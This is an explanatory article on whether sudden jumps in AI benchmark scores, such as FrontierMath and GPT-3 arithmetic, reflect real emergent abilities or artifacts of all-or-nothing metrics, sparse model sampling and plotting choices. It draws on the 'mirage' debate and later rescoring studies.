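# Sudden score jumps on hard AI benchmarks: real gains in ability or effects of measurement

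## What counts as a sudden jump, and what can produce one?

In July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, a test of research-level mathematics. By September 2026, the best score was 97.6%.

The earlier figure comes from 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, and the later one from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's announcement of the model that achieved it. A rise like this could mean that the models quickly gained a new ability, or that they improved steadily and the test detected the improvement only late. Researchers have argued since 2022 over which explanation fits language models, the text-predicting programs behind systems such as ChatGPT, and the argument depends on a few terms that are easy to confuse.

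### Benchmarks, metrics and abilities

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that people use to compare AI systems, along with a metric, the rule that turns a model's answers into a score. One example is FrontierMath, which belongs to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Under the rules in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the page that documents the current version, a model submits a short piece of Python code that returns its answer. The model gets 1 point if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong or missing.

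The same outputs can be scored with several metrics. Suppose a model adds 347 and 586 and writes 923 instead of 933. Under exact match, which gives 1 for a wholly correct answer and 0 for anything else, it scores 0. Under a metric that counts correct digits, it scores two out of three. A metric based on numerical distance gives an error of 10, or about 1%. A second model that wrote 133 would tie with the first under exact match and digit counting, but do far worse on distance. So even on the same task, the choice of metric can determine whether one model looks better than another.

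A score curve therefore describes one combination of task, metric and model family. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) analyzes reported jumps in terms of these combinations and argues that most of the jumps come from the metric. Much of its material comes from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of over 200 language tasks that has 39 preferred metrics and often applies several to one task.

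People usually use a benchmark to measure an underlying ability, such as skill at arithmetic or at research mathematics. They can't observe that ability directly, so they infer it from scores, and the inference is shaky even when the metric stays fixed. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, 2,000 random problems for each kind of arithmetic and counted only exactly correct answers. On four-digit addition, GPT-3 got 4.0% right when the prompt contained no worked example, 14.0% with one example and 25.5% with several. The model was the same each time, and none of the three scores alone is enough to establish whether it can add four-digit numbers.

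### Emergent abilities

The first well-known jump also came from GPT-3, which Brown and colleagues trained in a range of sizes. The second-largest version had 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It solved two-digit additions and subtractions about half the time and every other kind of arithmetic problem less than 10% of the time. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, solved 80.2% of three-digit additions. Memorization probably explains little of this, because a search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions. Many of the wrong answers also came from failing to carry a digit, which suggests that the model was attempting the calculation.

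Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) generalized from such cases in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. A model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls smoothly as developers add parameters, data and computation, but its performance on a particular task may jump abruptly. The paper compared this to weather, where a single day is harder to forecast than a seasonal average. On three-digit addition, no GPT-3 model under 6 billion parameters reached 1%, while the 13-billion model reached 8% and the 175-billion model 80%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects on which guessing yields 25%, every version of DeepMind's Gopher below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, while the 280-billion version scored 60%. The jump was smaller for Google models that write computer programs. Their share of correct programs rose from 6% to 13% as their size doubled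 from 68 to 138 billion parameters, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

A few months later, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) introduced the term that stuck in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a chart of performance against scale, the score stays near the level of random guessing up to some threshold and then climbs well above it. Their examples come from several model families and include word unscrambling and question answering in Persian from BIG-Bench. The most instructive example is Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it at any size when given one example, and Brown and colleagues suspected that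 the model's architecture or training objective was the cause. Greater scale turned out to be enough when PaLM, a Google model with the same general design, beat chance at 540 billion parameters.

Schaeffer and colleagues separate two properties in this definition. Sharpness means that the ability seems to go from absent to present almost at once, which anyone can check afterwards from the shape of the curve. Unpredictability means that the scale at which the jump happens seems impossible to foresee from smaller models. Neither property implies the other; water, for example, turns to steam abruptly but at a known temperature.

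The word "emergent" also has a broader and a stricter sense. CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from a research center at Georgetown University, describes the broad sense, in which everything a neural network learns to do is emergent because its designers specify only a simple structure and a training procedure. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in a survey also titled *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, side with Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, who want evidence of a new and simpler mechanism inside the network before calling an ability emergent. By that standard, an abrupt rise in benchmark scores is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. But the dispute over benchmark jumps has relied almost entirely on the definition of Wei and colleagues, which compares smaller models with larger ones. That definition only loosely fits a case like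 FrontierMath, where the record passed from company to company over 14 months.

Sharpness can have a number. BIG-Bench came with a score for it, which Schaeffer and colleagues reuse. Order the models by scale, let $y_i$ be the performance of model $i$, and compute

$$E = \frac{\mathrm{sign}(\arg\max_i y_i - \arg\min_i y_i)\,(\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{median}\{(y_i - y_{i-1})^2\}}}$$

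The numerator is the range of the scores, with a plus sign if the best model is larger than the worst. The denominator is a typical step between neighboring models, calculated as the square root of the median squared step. Berti and colleagues give an example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The range is 85 points, the steps are 5, 10 and 70, and the median squared step is 100, so $E = 85/10 = 8.5$. They regard that as a visible jump, although by their account Schaeffer and colleagues reserved the label "emergent" for values above 100. If a fifth model with a score of 50% is added between the last two, the steps become 5, 10, 30 and 40, the median squared step rises to 500, and $E$ drops to about 3.8, even though the original four models haven't changed.

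### Sudden against what?

News reports plot benchmark scores against release dates, while Wei and colleagues plot them against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The same scores can look sudden on one plot and steady on the other. Suppose three models come out a year apart, with 1, 2 and 64 units of training compute, and score 10%, 20% and 70%. Plotted by release date, the scores rise 10 points in the first year and 50 in the second, which looks like a breakthrough. Plotted against compute on a logarithmic axis, which is usual for scaling charts, they form a straight line because every doubling adds 10 points. On a linear compute axis, they show a quick early gain and then a long slowdown, because the first extra unit added 10 points and the next 62 units added 50.

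Scale can be measured in several ways, including training compute and parameter count. Wei and colleagues found that curves against the two look alike, but only because the developers of most model families had increased both together. DeepMind's Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters of the company's earlier model Gopher, but took about as much compute to train. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance while two larger models, GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA, stayed near it, perhaps because PaLM had better training data. If scores on those tasks are plotted against parameter count, the ability appears and then disappears. For such reasons, Wei and colleagues also plotted MMLU scores against how well each model predicts a standard sample of Wikipedia text, and they came to treat emergence as a function of many correlated variables. Developers now seldom publish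 training compute for their newest systems, so scores can often be plotted only against release date.

The scale of the vertical axis also affects how sudden a rise looks. GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition went from under 1% to 8% to 80%. On an ordinary scale, the line turns sharply upward, because the score rose by roughly 7 points and then by 72. On a logarithmic scale, the line is close to straight, because the score grew at least eightfold and then tenfold. Schaeffer and colleagues use logarithmic charts to argue that small models were improving all along. Berti and colleagues answer that a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% is a large jump on any scale. For the same scores, a logarithmic chart makes early improvement easier to see, and an ordinary one shows how many more sums the model gets right.

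A rise can also look sudden because there are few models between two sizes. OpenAI's GPT-3 family had no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, a gap of more than thirteenfold. The score rose from 8% to 80% somewhere in that gap, and the data don't show whether it did so at once or gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues count this thin sampling of large models among the sources of apparent emergence. Berti and colleagues describe an analysis by Sun and Wang that covered far more models. It used two snapshots of a public leaderboard, with 1,186 and 4,569 models, and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. That result is evidence against a threshold shared by all models. It is weaker evidence against sharp transitions within single families, because pooling families that jump at different sizes would produce a gradual curve.

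The rise in FrontierMath scores looks less like a sudden jump when intermediate models are included. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes a run in which GPT-5 Pro, a 2025 OpenAI model, solved 13% of Tier 4. OpenAI's September 2026 table lists Claude Opus 5 at 73.2%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.0%, and both Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 at 87.8%, so the last rise, to 97.6%, was about ten points. The overall rise was still very fast, but the first and last scores are not based on the same questions, because Epoch AI corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed 7 others in June 2026.

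### Candidate causes

A metric artifact is a feature of a score curve that comes from the scoring rule or the test conditions, without a matching change in the model. Several of the causes below produce artifacts, others involve a real change in the model, and a single jump can have more than one cause.

- The scoring rule may give nothing for a partly correct answer, so that the score stays near zero while the model gets more and more of each answer right.
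- The number of attempts may go up, and if a problem counts as solved when any attempt succeeds, the score rises with it: GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of Tier 4 in each of two runs, but 17% if either run counts.
- The items may cluster at about the same difficulty, in which case a modest gain in ability carries a model past most of them at nearly the same time.
- The test may be too small to register weak performance, since a single problem out of the 48 in the original private set was worth 2 points, more than the difference between "about 5%" and the 6.3% that Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, gives as the best score at launch.
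- The harness, meaning the software around the model that decides what it sees, remembers and may do, can improve, or the budget can grow beyond limits such as the 1,000,000 tokens (short pieces of text) that Epoch AI allows per FrontierMath problem.
- Developers may train a model on material close to the test, which raises its score there by more than it raises the ability the test is supposed to measure.
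- The model itself may change abruptly, for instance because a problem with $l$ successive steps of reasoning needs a network of at least about $l$ layers, a possibility that Wei and colleagues raise.

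## How does all-or-nothing scoring turn steady improvement into a jump?

Suppose a model has to write a 20-token answer and earns a point only if every token is right. A model that gets one token in five wrong will almost never score, and it can improve a great deal before its score noticeably rises. In a 2023 NeurIPS paper, Schaeffer and colleagues based their explanation of emergent abilities on this effect. They argue that the error rate per token falls smoothly as models grow, and that researchers make the progress look abrupt by choosing a metric that distorts it.

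### From loss to exact match

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each one, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The cross-entropy loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6.

On average over large amounts of text, this loss tends to fall as a power law when developers make models larger. Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the same is true of the tokens in an answer. For a model with $N$ parameters,

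$$\ell(N) = \left(\frac{c}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $c$ and $\alpha$ are positive constants. They use the power law only as an illustration, since the argument needs no more than a smooth decline. Because the loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, the probability of a correct token is

$$p(N) = e^{-\ell(N)}$$

If the answer has $L$ tokens and the model gets each of them right independently of the others, the chance of a completely correct answer is

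$$\text{exact match} \approx p(N)^L = e^{-L\,(c/N)^{\alpha}}$$

The expected number of wrong tokens is about $L(1-p)$, which changes in direct proportion to the error rate. For a 20-token answer, the two metrics look like this:

| Accuracy per token | Loss per token | Expected wrong tokens | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.51 | 8 | 0.004% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 4 | 1% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 2 | 12% |
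| 95% | 0.05 | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.2 | 82% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 60% to 80% halves the number of mistakes but adds only about one point to the exact-match score, while raising it from 95% to 99% adds 46 points. Someone who saw only the exact-match scores would conclude that the first two models lacked the ability and that the last one had acquired it.

On a logarithmic size axis, a longer answer moves the score curve to the right without changing its shape. The exponent in the formula, $L(c/N)^{\alpha}$, equals $(cL^{1/\alpha}/N)^{\alpha}$, so multiplying the length by $L$ has the same effect as multiplying $c$ by $L^{1/\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a model must be 400 times larger to reach the same score on a 20-token answer as on a one-token answer. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (Alpay and Alakkad, 2026) derives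 the same factor, $L^{1/\alpha}$, for answers with several separate fields.

So on the usual chart, a longer answer delays the rise without making it steeper. Miranda, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, said in a 2024 interview with AIhub that the formula produces a sharp rise even for a single token. Its steepness depends on $\alpha$. Exact match goes from 10% to 90% when the loss falls by a factor of 22, which takes a 31-fold increase in model size if $\alpha = 0.9$ and a 480-fold increase if $\alpha = 0.5$. The metric can hide early progress, but it can't produce a fast rise unless the loss on the answer's tokens is already falling quickly.

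### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on the GPT-3 family, where earlier papers had reported some of the best-known jumps. They used the four models that outsiders could query, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The tasks were multiplying two two-digit numbers and adding two four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt.

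If the explanation is right, changing the metric should remove the jump even though the outputs stay the same. The researchers replaced exact match with token edit distance, the smallest number of token additions, deletions or replacements needed to turn the output into the correct answer. On answers of four or five digits, scores jumped as model size increased under exact match, but scores for the same outputs improved gradually under token edit distance.

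The explanation also implies that small models should score slightly above zero on exact match if the test is large enough to show it. The smallest score above zero that a test can record is one divided by its number of items. A model that gets 20% of digits right should get about one five-digit answer in 3,000 right, so it would almost certainly score zero on a 100-item test. Schaeffer and colleagues generated more problems and found that all four models beat chance on both tasks. Chance is very low here, because random digits match a five-digit answer only once in 100,000 tries. The result therefore shows that the small models had learned something about the answers, but not that they could do the arithmetic.

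The results matched the last prediction, which was that as answers grew from one digit to five, accuracy would fall roughly geometrically and edit distance would increase roughly linearly.

Even with edit distance, there are too few models to reveal a step that would fall somewhere in the 26-fold gap between the two largest. The derivation also doesn't match part of the experiment. The researchers ran the models at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At temperature 1, a model picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities, as the derivation assumes. At temperature 0, it always picks the most probable token, so a digit changes from wrong to right as soon as the correct digit becomes the most probable. Counting wrong digits at temperature 0 therefore still involves a threshold, though a smaller one than exact match does.

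### Which metrics produce jumps on BIG-Bench

Schaeffer and colleagues could not access the other model families with reported jumps, so they analyzed published BIG-Bench results. They reasoned that if the jumps in ability were real, a model family that showed one on a task should show it under every reasonable metric. Using BIG-Bench's measure of sharpness, which they call the emergence score, they found possible emergence under at most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics.

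A high emergence score only suggests a jump, so "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also used a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei, the lead author of the paper that defined the term, had compiled by hand. The BIG-Bench cases on the list involved only 4 of the 39 metrics, and over 92% of them involved either exact match or multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade gives 1 if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise.

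That concentration fits the explanation, but the paper doesn't report what share of BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics. If most do, most reported jumps would fall under them even if the metrics didn't cause the jumps. Comparing different metrics on the same task is a stronger test, and Schaeffer and colleagues could do this directly for LaMDA because BIG-Bench includes that family's outputs. They took tasks on which LaMDA jumped under multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score. With two options, this is the squared difference between 1 and the probability that the model gives to the correct one, so lower is better. A model whose probability on the correct option rises from 0.40 to 0.48 to 0.52 gets grades of 0, 0 and 1, but Brier scores of 0.36, 0.27 and 0.23. LaMDA's jumps disappeared under the Brier score. However, Berti and colleagues count only three tasks in the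 sample, and note that one of them, on matching Swahili and English proverbs, showed no emergence under the original metric either.

Schaeffer and colleagues also worry that some jumps may be due to chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, and they assume about 40 metrics per task and 10 model families. They put the number of combinations at around a million, but the product is 88,000. Even among 88,000 curves, a search for sudden rises will find some that arose by chance, particularly on tasks with few items. This matters most for small jumps found by searching. Chance can't explain a rise as large as GPT-3's on three-digit addition, because with 2,000 problems the sampling error on a score of 8% is well under one percentage point.

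### Making jumps on purpose

If metrics can create apparent jumps, researchers should be able to produce one where nobody has reported any. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on image tasks because they knew of no abrupt transitions in vision models.

In one experiment, researchers used CIFAR100, a standard collection of small photographs, to train autoencoders, which are networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. The researchers then measured the share of test images with an error below a fixed cutoff. For some cutoffs, the same networks seemed to suddenly gain the ability to reconstruct images. In another experiment, networks classified handwritten characters in sequences of up to five, and a sequence counted as correct only if every label was right. Accuracy on single characters improved gradually, while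 accuracy on whole sequences jumped. The same pattern appeared in a third experiment with sets of handwritten digits.

These experiments show that a metric is enough to create a jump, but not that a metric caused any particular jump in a language model. Schaeffer and colleagues write that nothing in their paper should be taken to mean that language models cannot have emergent abilities, only that some of the reported ones appear to be mirages. They had used stronger wording a few months earlier, in the caption to the main figure of their May 2023 preprint, where they concluded that researchers' metrics create emergent abilities. In the corresponding sentence of the conference version, they conclude that metrics can explain the observations without a fundamental change in the models.

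### Later tests on newer models

Son, Ko and Choi (2025), in *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage*, found a similar pattern in a task where the parts of an answer are reasoning steps. They wrote programs that generate questions about Korean holidays, ages and zodiac signs, with worked solutions of up to seven steps, and gave 100 questions to 20 language models. Models trained with less than about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations scored close to zero. Scores climbed quickly above that level, up to 45% for OpenAI's o1.

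Son and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, find the step at which each wrong solution first failed. They set aside the five best models and fitted a straight line to the accuracy of the rest at each step. This fit correctly predicted the best models' accuracy at every step except the last. In the zodiac questions, the last step is a simple division, which is an unlikely place for a new ability to appear. They therefore suggest that the jump comes from errors that accumulate over the steps.

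That is plausible, but accumulation alone should make the straight line fit a little worse at each step, so it isn't clear why the fit would fail only at the end. It may have failed there because most of the weaker models scored zero, which left no trend to extrapolate. Each of the two question types also had only 50 items, so one question changed the score by two percentage points.

Alpay and Alakkad gave nine models 23 problems whose answers could be checked exactly. Six of these required a model to find the size at which a given curve crosses a threshold and the amount by which the curve rises there. Qwen3 14B got all six completely right, and the other eight models got none. Most of this jump remains when each number earns credit separately, since the other models then score at most about 1 point out of 6 and Qwen3 scores 6. The partial-credit scores therefore don't give much support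 to Alpay and Alakkad's view that the jump is a metric artifact of requiring two correct numbers per problem. The comparison is also weak evidence about the effect of scale, because Qwen3 14B is smaller than several of the models that failed.

### Are token errors independent?

The formula $p^L$ assumes that getting one token right doesn't affect the chance of getting another right. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this assumption is false, but defend it as an approximation that reproduces the reported curves. How much the error matters depends on why the tokens' correctness is related.

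When a model writes a wrong token, it has to continue from wrong text, which can make further mistakes more likely. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) analyzes this effect mathematically and calls it drift. Drift doesn't affect the exact-match calculation, because the answer has already failed at the first wrong token. For any single question, the chance that a model samples the complete answer is exactly the product of its chances on each token, given that all the earlier ones were correct. This follows from the rules of probability and doesn't require the tokens to be independent. Drift does affect edit distance, which can grow faster than $L(1-p)$ when one mistake leads to others.

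A larger problem is that tokens differ in difficulty. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that only a small share of tokens, perhaps 5% to 10%, involve a real risk of derailing an answer, while grammar and context nearly determine the rest. They propose

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

for an answer of $n$ tokens with $k$ key tokens, where $e_{\text{key}}$ and $e_{\text{non}}$ are the error rates on key tokens and on the others. If each of 1,000 tokens carries a 1% risk, the whole answer is right 0.004% of the time. If only 50 tokens carry that risk and the others are safe, it is right 61% of the time. The relevant exponent is then the number of difficult choices, which may be far smaller than the number of tokens. Arbuzov and colleagues assembled this model from other people's findings, and nobody has yet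 measured all its terms on one benchmark.

Questions also differ in difficulty, so average accuracy can be a poor guide to the score. If a model gets 99% of tokens right on half of a test's questions and 60% on the other half, and each answer is 20 tokens long, its average accuracy per token is 79.5%. With that average, the formula gives a score of $0.795^{20}$, or about 1%. But the model would get 82% of the easier half completely right and almost none of the harder half, so it would score 41%. When questions vary this much, progress shows up in exact-match scores much earlier than the formula predicts.

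The most direct measurements come from Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*. They gave about 200,000 prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, on eight repetitive tasks such as reversing lists, and varied the length of each task. They report that the independent-error formula does not fit the data well. In their alternative, small errors accumulate as the model processes the text, and a wrong token appears when their total passes a threshold. Accuracy then depends on the length of the task $c$, a noise rate $r$ and the number $q$ of plausible ways to go wrong. For $q = 2$, the expression simplifies to

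$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

In Raju and Netrapalli's formula, halving the noise rate roughly doubles accuracy when accuracy is low, so a score of 1% becomes 2%. If token errors are instead independent, halving the error rate per token from 20% to 10% raises the score on a 20-token answer from 1% to 12%. All-or-nothing scoring therefore produces a gentler rise under their formula than under $p^L$, and if their formula holds, a very steep rise must have some further cause. However, they varied the length of the task within each model, not the size of the model, so applying the formula to jumps between models is an extrapolation. The formula also failed completely on one task until they modified the problem.

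### Objections to the explanation

Berti and colleagues dispute whether edit distance measures arithmetic at all, because it ignores how far the answer is from the true sum. That would be a serious fault in a test of arithmetic skill, but Schaeffer and colleagues use edit distance to find out whether outputs change gradually where exact match shows a jump, which doesn't require a good measure of skill. A smooth curve may still partly track something other than the ability to add, because a model can improve its edit-distance score by learning how long the answer should be, or by getting the last digit right without understanding carrying.

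They also object that Schaeffer and colleagues claim only a "qualitative" match between formula and data, with no error bounds or statistical tests. GPT-3's published scores on three-digit addition allow a rough check. Under the formula, the negative logarithm of the exact-match score equals $L$ times the loss, so it should fall as a power law as models grow, whatever the length of the answer. The scores were about 1%, 8% and 80% for models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the negative logarithms are 4.6, 2.5 and 0.22. A power law through the first two values predicts a score of 72% for the largest model, or 79% if the smallest model had 6.7 billion parameters, the size Schaeffer and colleagues list. The small scores are rounded, so either prediction could be off by roughly ten points, but both are close to the 80% that GPT-3 achieved, which means this famous jump is about what the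 formula predicts.

The same check shows when the formula would fail. Berti and colleagues describe four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, which gives an emergence score of only 8.5. If each model is larger than the previous one by the same factor, a power law fitted to the first three predicts about 30% for the fourth. A score of 90% would be a real break from the trend, unless the fourth model were nearly nine such steps larger than the third instead of one. So Berti and colleagues are right that a low emergence score doesn't rule out a discontinuity.

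The emergence score is a poor way to detect jumps because it depends heavily on how flat the curve is among the smaller models. Scores of 0%, 0.5%, 1% and 90% give 180, while GPT-3's 1%, 8% and 80%, on their own, give only about 1.5. Any fixed cutoff would therefore classify similar jumps differently depending on how many weak models the developer had trained. In defense of Schaeffer and colleagues, their paper doesn't state the cutoff of 100 that Berti and colleagues attribute to it, and their analysis of Wei's hand-made list doesn't use the emergence score. They got nearly the same result from that list, with 4 metrics instead of 5.

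The most damaging objection is that some jumps remain when models receive partial credit. From the results of Wei and colleagues, Berti and colleagues list a modified form of arithmetic, questions about the periodic table, translation from French to English, and transcription into the phonetic alphabet. Partial credit doesn't guarantee a continuous metric, which partly answers the objection. Researchers often score translations with BLEU, which compares runs of one, two, three and four words with a reference translation and takes the geometric mean of the four match rates. If any rate is zero, the score is zero. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that even a perfect three-word translation can score zero, because it contains no run of four words. In their simulations, BLEU also fell sharply when the error rate per token rose slightly, for example from 5% to 10%.

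This could explain the jump in translation, but it doesn't settle what caused the others. The derivation also doesn't guarantee that the loss on a particular task falls smoothly. The evidence for power laws comes mostly from averages over large bodies of text, and an average can decline steadily while the loss on one kind of problem drops all at once. Schaeffer and colleagues accept this possibility. They discuss work by Caballero and colleagues, who describe scaling with power laws that break at certain points, and conclude that some abilities might appear abruptly because of these breaks while others only seem to because of the metric. Telling the two apart requires a score that has no threshold at any stage. One candidate is the largest loss on any single token of the answer, a continuous stand-in for exact match. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) applied this score to models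 trained on addition from different random starting points, and the results still fell into separate clusters.

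## Do any jumps survive when the score is continuous?

Since 2023, several groups have used continuous metrics to rescore models whose output probabilities they could read, and some abrupt changes remained. If all-or-nothing scoring explained every jump, all of them would have become gentle slopes. However, a curve can also bend sharply under a continuous metric, so what these results mean depends on the kind of change that remained.

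### Bends, flat stretches and gaps

The formula for exact match on a 20-token answer raises the accuracy per token to the power of 20. This function is continuous and strictly increasing, so the two scores rank any set of models in the same order, even though one curve is steep where the other is almost straight. Rescaling with an increasing function can turn the curve of any score that rises from each model to the next into a straight line or something close to a step. A bend therefore shows only that progress was uneven in the chosen units. Nobody knows whether the natural unit of ability is probability, the logarithm of probability, or log-odds (the logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate), so a bend alone is weak evidence that a model changed abruptly.

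A flat stretch is harder to remove, because models with exactly the same score will still be tied after any rescaling. But researchers only know that scores are equal to within the noise of the test, and a suitable rescaling can magnify a small rise that the noise had hidden.

A gap between two groups of results also survives. Suppose a developer trains 200 models of the same size that differ only in their random starting points. Some score near 5%, others near 90%, and none between 20% and 80%. Applying any continuous, strictly increasing function to the scores keeps the models in order, so no model will land between the new values of 20% and 80%, although the two groups may move closer together.

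This holds only for an empty interval, not for a dip in a histogram. For example, if the log-odds of success follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation above about 1.4, the success rates have two peaks, one toward 0% and one toward 100%. A threshold isn't continuous, so it can also create a gap where none existed. Researchers who find two clusters in accuracy therefore still have to look for them in the loss.

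### A threshold in pretraining loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) report one flat stretch in performance in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They doubted that model size was the right horizontal axis, because Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA had beaten the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU after training on more and better-filtered text. They instead plotted performance against pretraining loss, the average loss on the text a model learns from.

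The researchers trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. About every 43 billion tokens, they saved a copy and tested it on 12 datasets. Copies with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight datasets, scores improved from the start. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. Those four were MMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark called C-Eval, and the mathematical word problems of GSM8K in English and in Chinese. The scores of another 28 models, with up to 6 billion parameters and at most 500 billion tokens of training, stayed close to the level of guessing on all four.

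Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability that the model gave to the correct option stayed flat, then rose at about the same loss as accuracy did. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but they don't count this as progress on the task. Their version adds up the squared errors over all four options. A model that always answers A with full confidence gets 0 on the quarter of questions where A is correct and 2 on the rest, averaging 1.5. A model that gives each option 25% gets $0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75$. Neither model uses the question, so an improvement from 1.5 to 0.75 can come entirely from learning not to favor one letter. Only scores below 0.75 show knowledge of the answers, and those appeared after the threshold.

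They apply the same reasoning to LaMDA, whose jumps on BIG-Bench had disappeared under the Brier score. They calculate that only the largest LaMDA model beat a uniform guess, so they see a threshold in the smooth curve. This argument is weaker than their own experiment because it depends on an assumption about how the 2023 paper normalized its scores.

Du and colleagues summarize their results with a formula in which performance above chance is

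$$\text{performance}(L) = \begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $L$ is the pretraining loss, $\eta$ is the threshold and $f$ increases as the loss falls. With a fixed amount of training text, loss depends on the number of parameters $N$ roughly as $L = L_\infty + (N_0/N)^{\alpha}$, where $L_\infty$ is the loss that no model can get below. The ability then appears once $N$ exceeds $N_0(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$. If $\alpha = 0.5$, a task whose threshold is half as far above $L_\infty$ needs a model four times as large.

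This formula does not require a sudden leap. Du and colleagues describe the rise after the threshold as gradual, so the threshold marks the start of improvement rather than a jump from poor to good performance. It is still important for forecasting, because earlier scores show no sign of the later rise.

### Can guessing explain the flat stretch?

On a four-option test, a model that ignores the question scores about 25%, however much its general language ability improves. This floor hides only a little early learning. MMLU has 14,042 test questions, so the standard error of a guesser's score is about 0.4 percentage points. A model that knew 1% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 25.75%, which is two standard errors above chance. On C-Eval, which has 1,346 questions, a model would have to know about 3% of the answers to be that far above chance. A long flat stretch near 25% on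 MMLU therefore means that the model could use almost none of its knowledge to answer the questions.

A model may know some of the answers on MMLU before its score rises, because it also has to connect each answer to the right letter. Its knowledge doesn't affect its score until it can make that connection, and then the score rises to reflect everything it had already learned. Du and colleagues instead argue that MMLU and C-Eval are harder tests. They point out that the same models improved from the start on RACE, a reading test with a similar prompt format, which suggests that the letters aren't the only obstacle.

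GSM8K doesn't have this floor, because guessing almost never gives the right number. But a model gets credit only if its final answer is exactly correct after several steps of reasoning, so early progress might not show up in the score. Du and colleagues didn't try a continuous metric on GSM8K. Their evidence is strongest for MMLU and C-Eval, where the continuous metrics agree with accuracy.

### How wrong options break a smooth trend

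Other continuous metrics do give smooth curves on multiple-choice tests. Du and colleagues discuss a study by Xia and colleagues, who measured the probability that models gave to the correct option and found steady improvement on almost all of BIG-Bench. But the wrong options can become more probable at the same time. A model that learns how exam answers are usually worded will give more probability to every option without getting better at choosing the correct one.

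Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured how much this matters. Three of them had written the 2023 paper that called emergent abilities a mirage. They used five families of openly available models, with between 70 million and 13 billion parameters, and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how closely a model's score tracked the computation used to train it. They repeated this at every stage in the calculation of accuracy:

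$$\log p_{\text{vocab}} \;\rightarrow\; p_{\text{vocab}} \;\rightarrow\; p_{\text{choices}} = \frac{p_{\text{vocab}}(\text{correct})}{\sum_i p_{\text{vocab}}(\text{option}_i)} \;\rightarrow\; \text{accuracy}$$

The calculation starts with the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct option out of everything it could write. Taking the exponential recovers that probability, and dividing it by the total probability of all the listed options gives the correct option's share. Accuracy is 1 if that share is the largest and 0 otherwise.

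The exponential is an increasing function, so it leaves the ranking of the models unchanged. Dividing by the total can change the ranking, because it brings in the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct option from 0.002 to 0.01, while the probability of the only wrong option goes from 0.001 to 0.03. The log-likelihood of the correct option improves, but its share of the total falls from 67% to 25%, and accuracy goes from 1 to 0.

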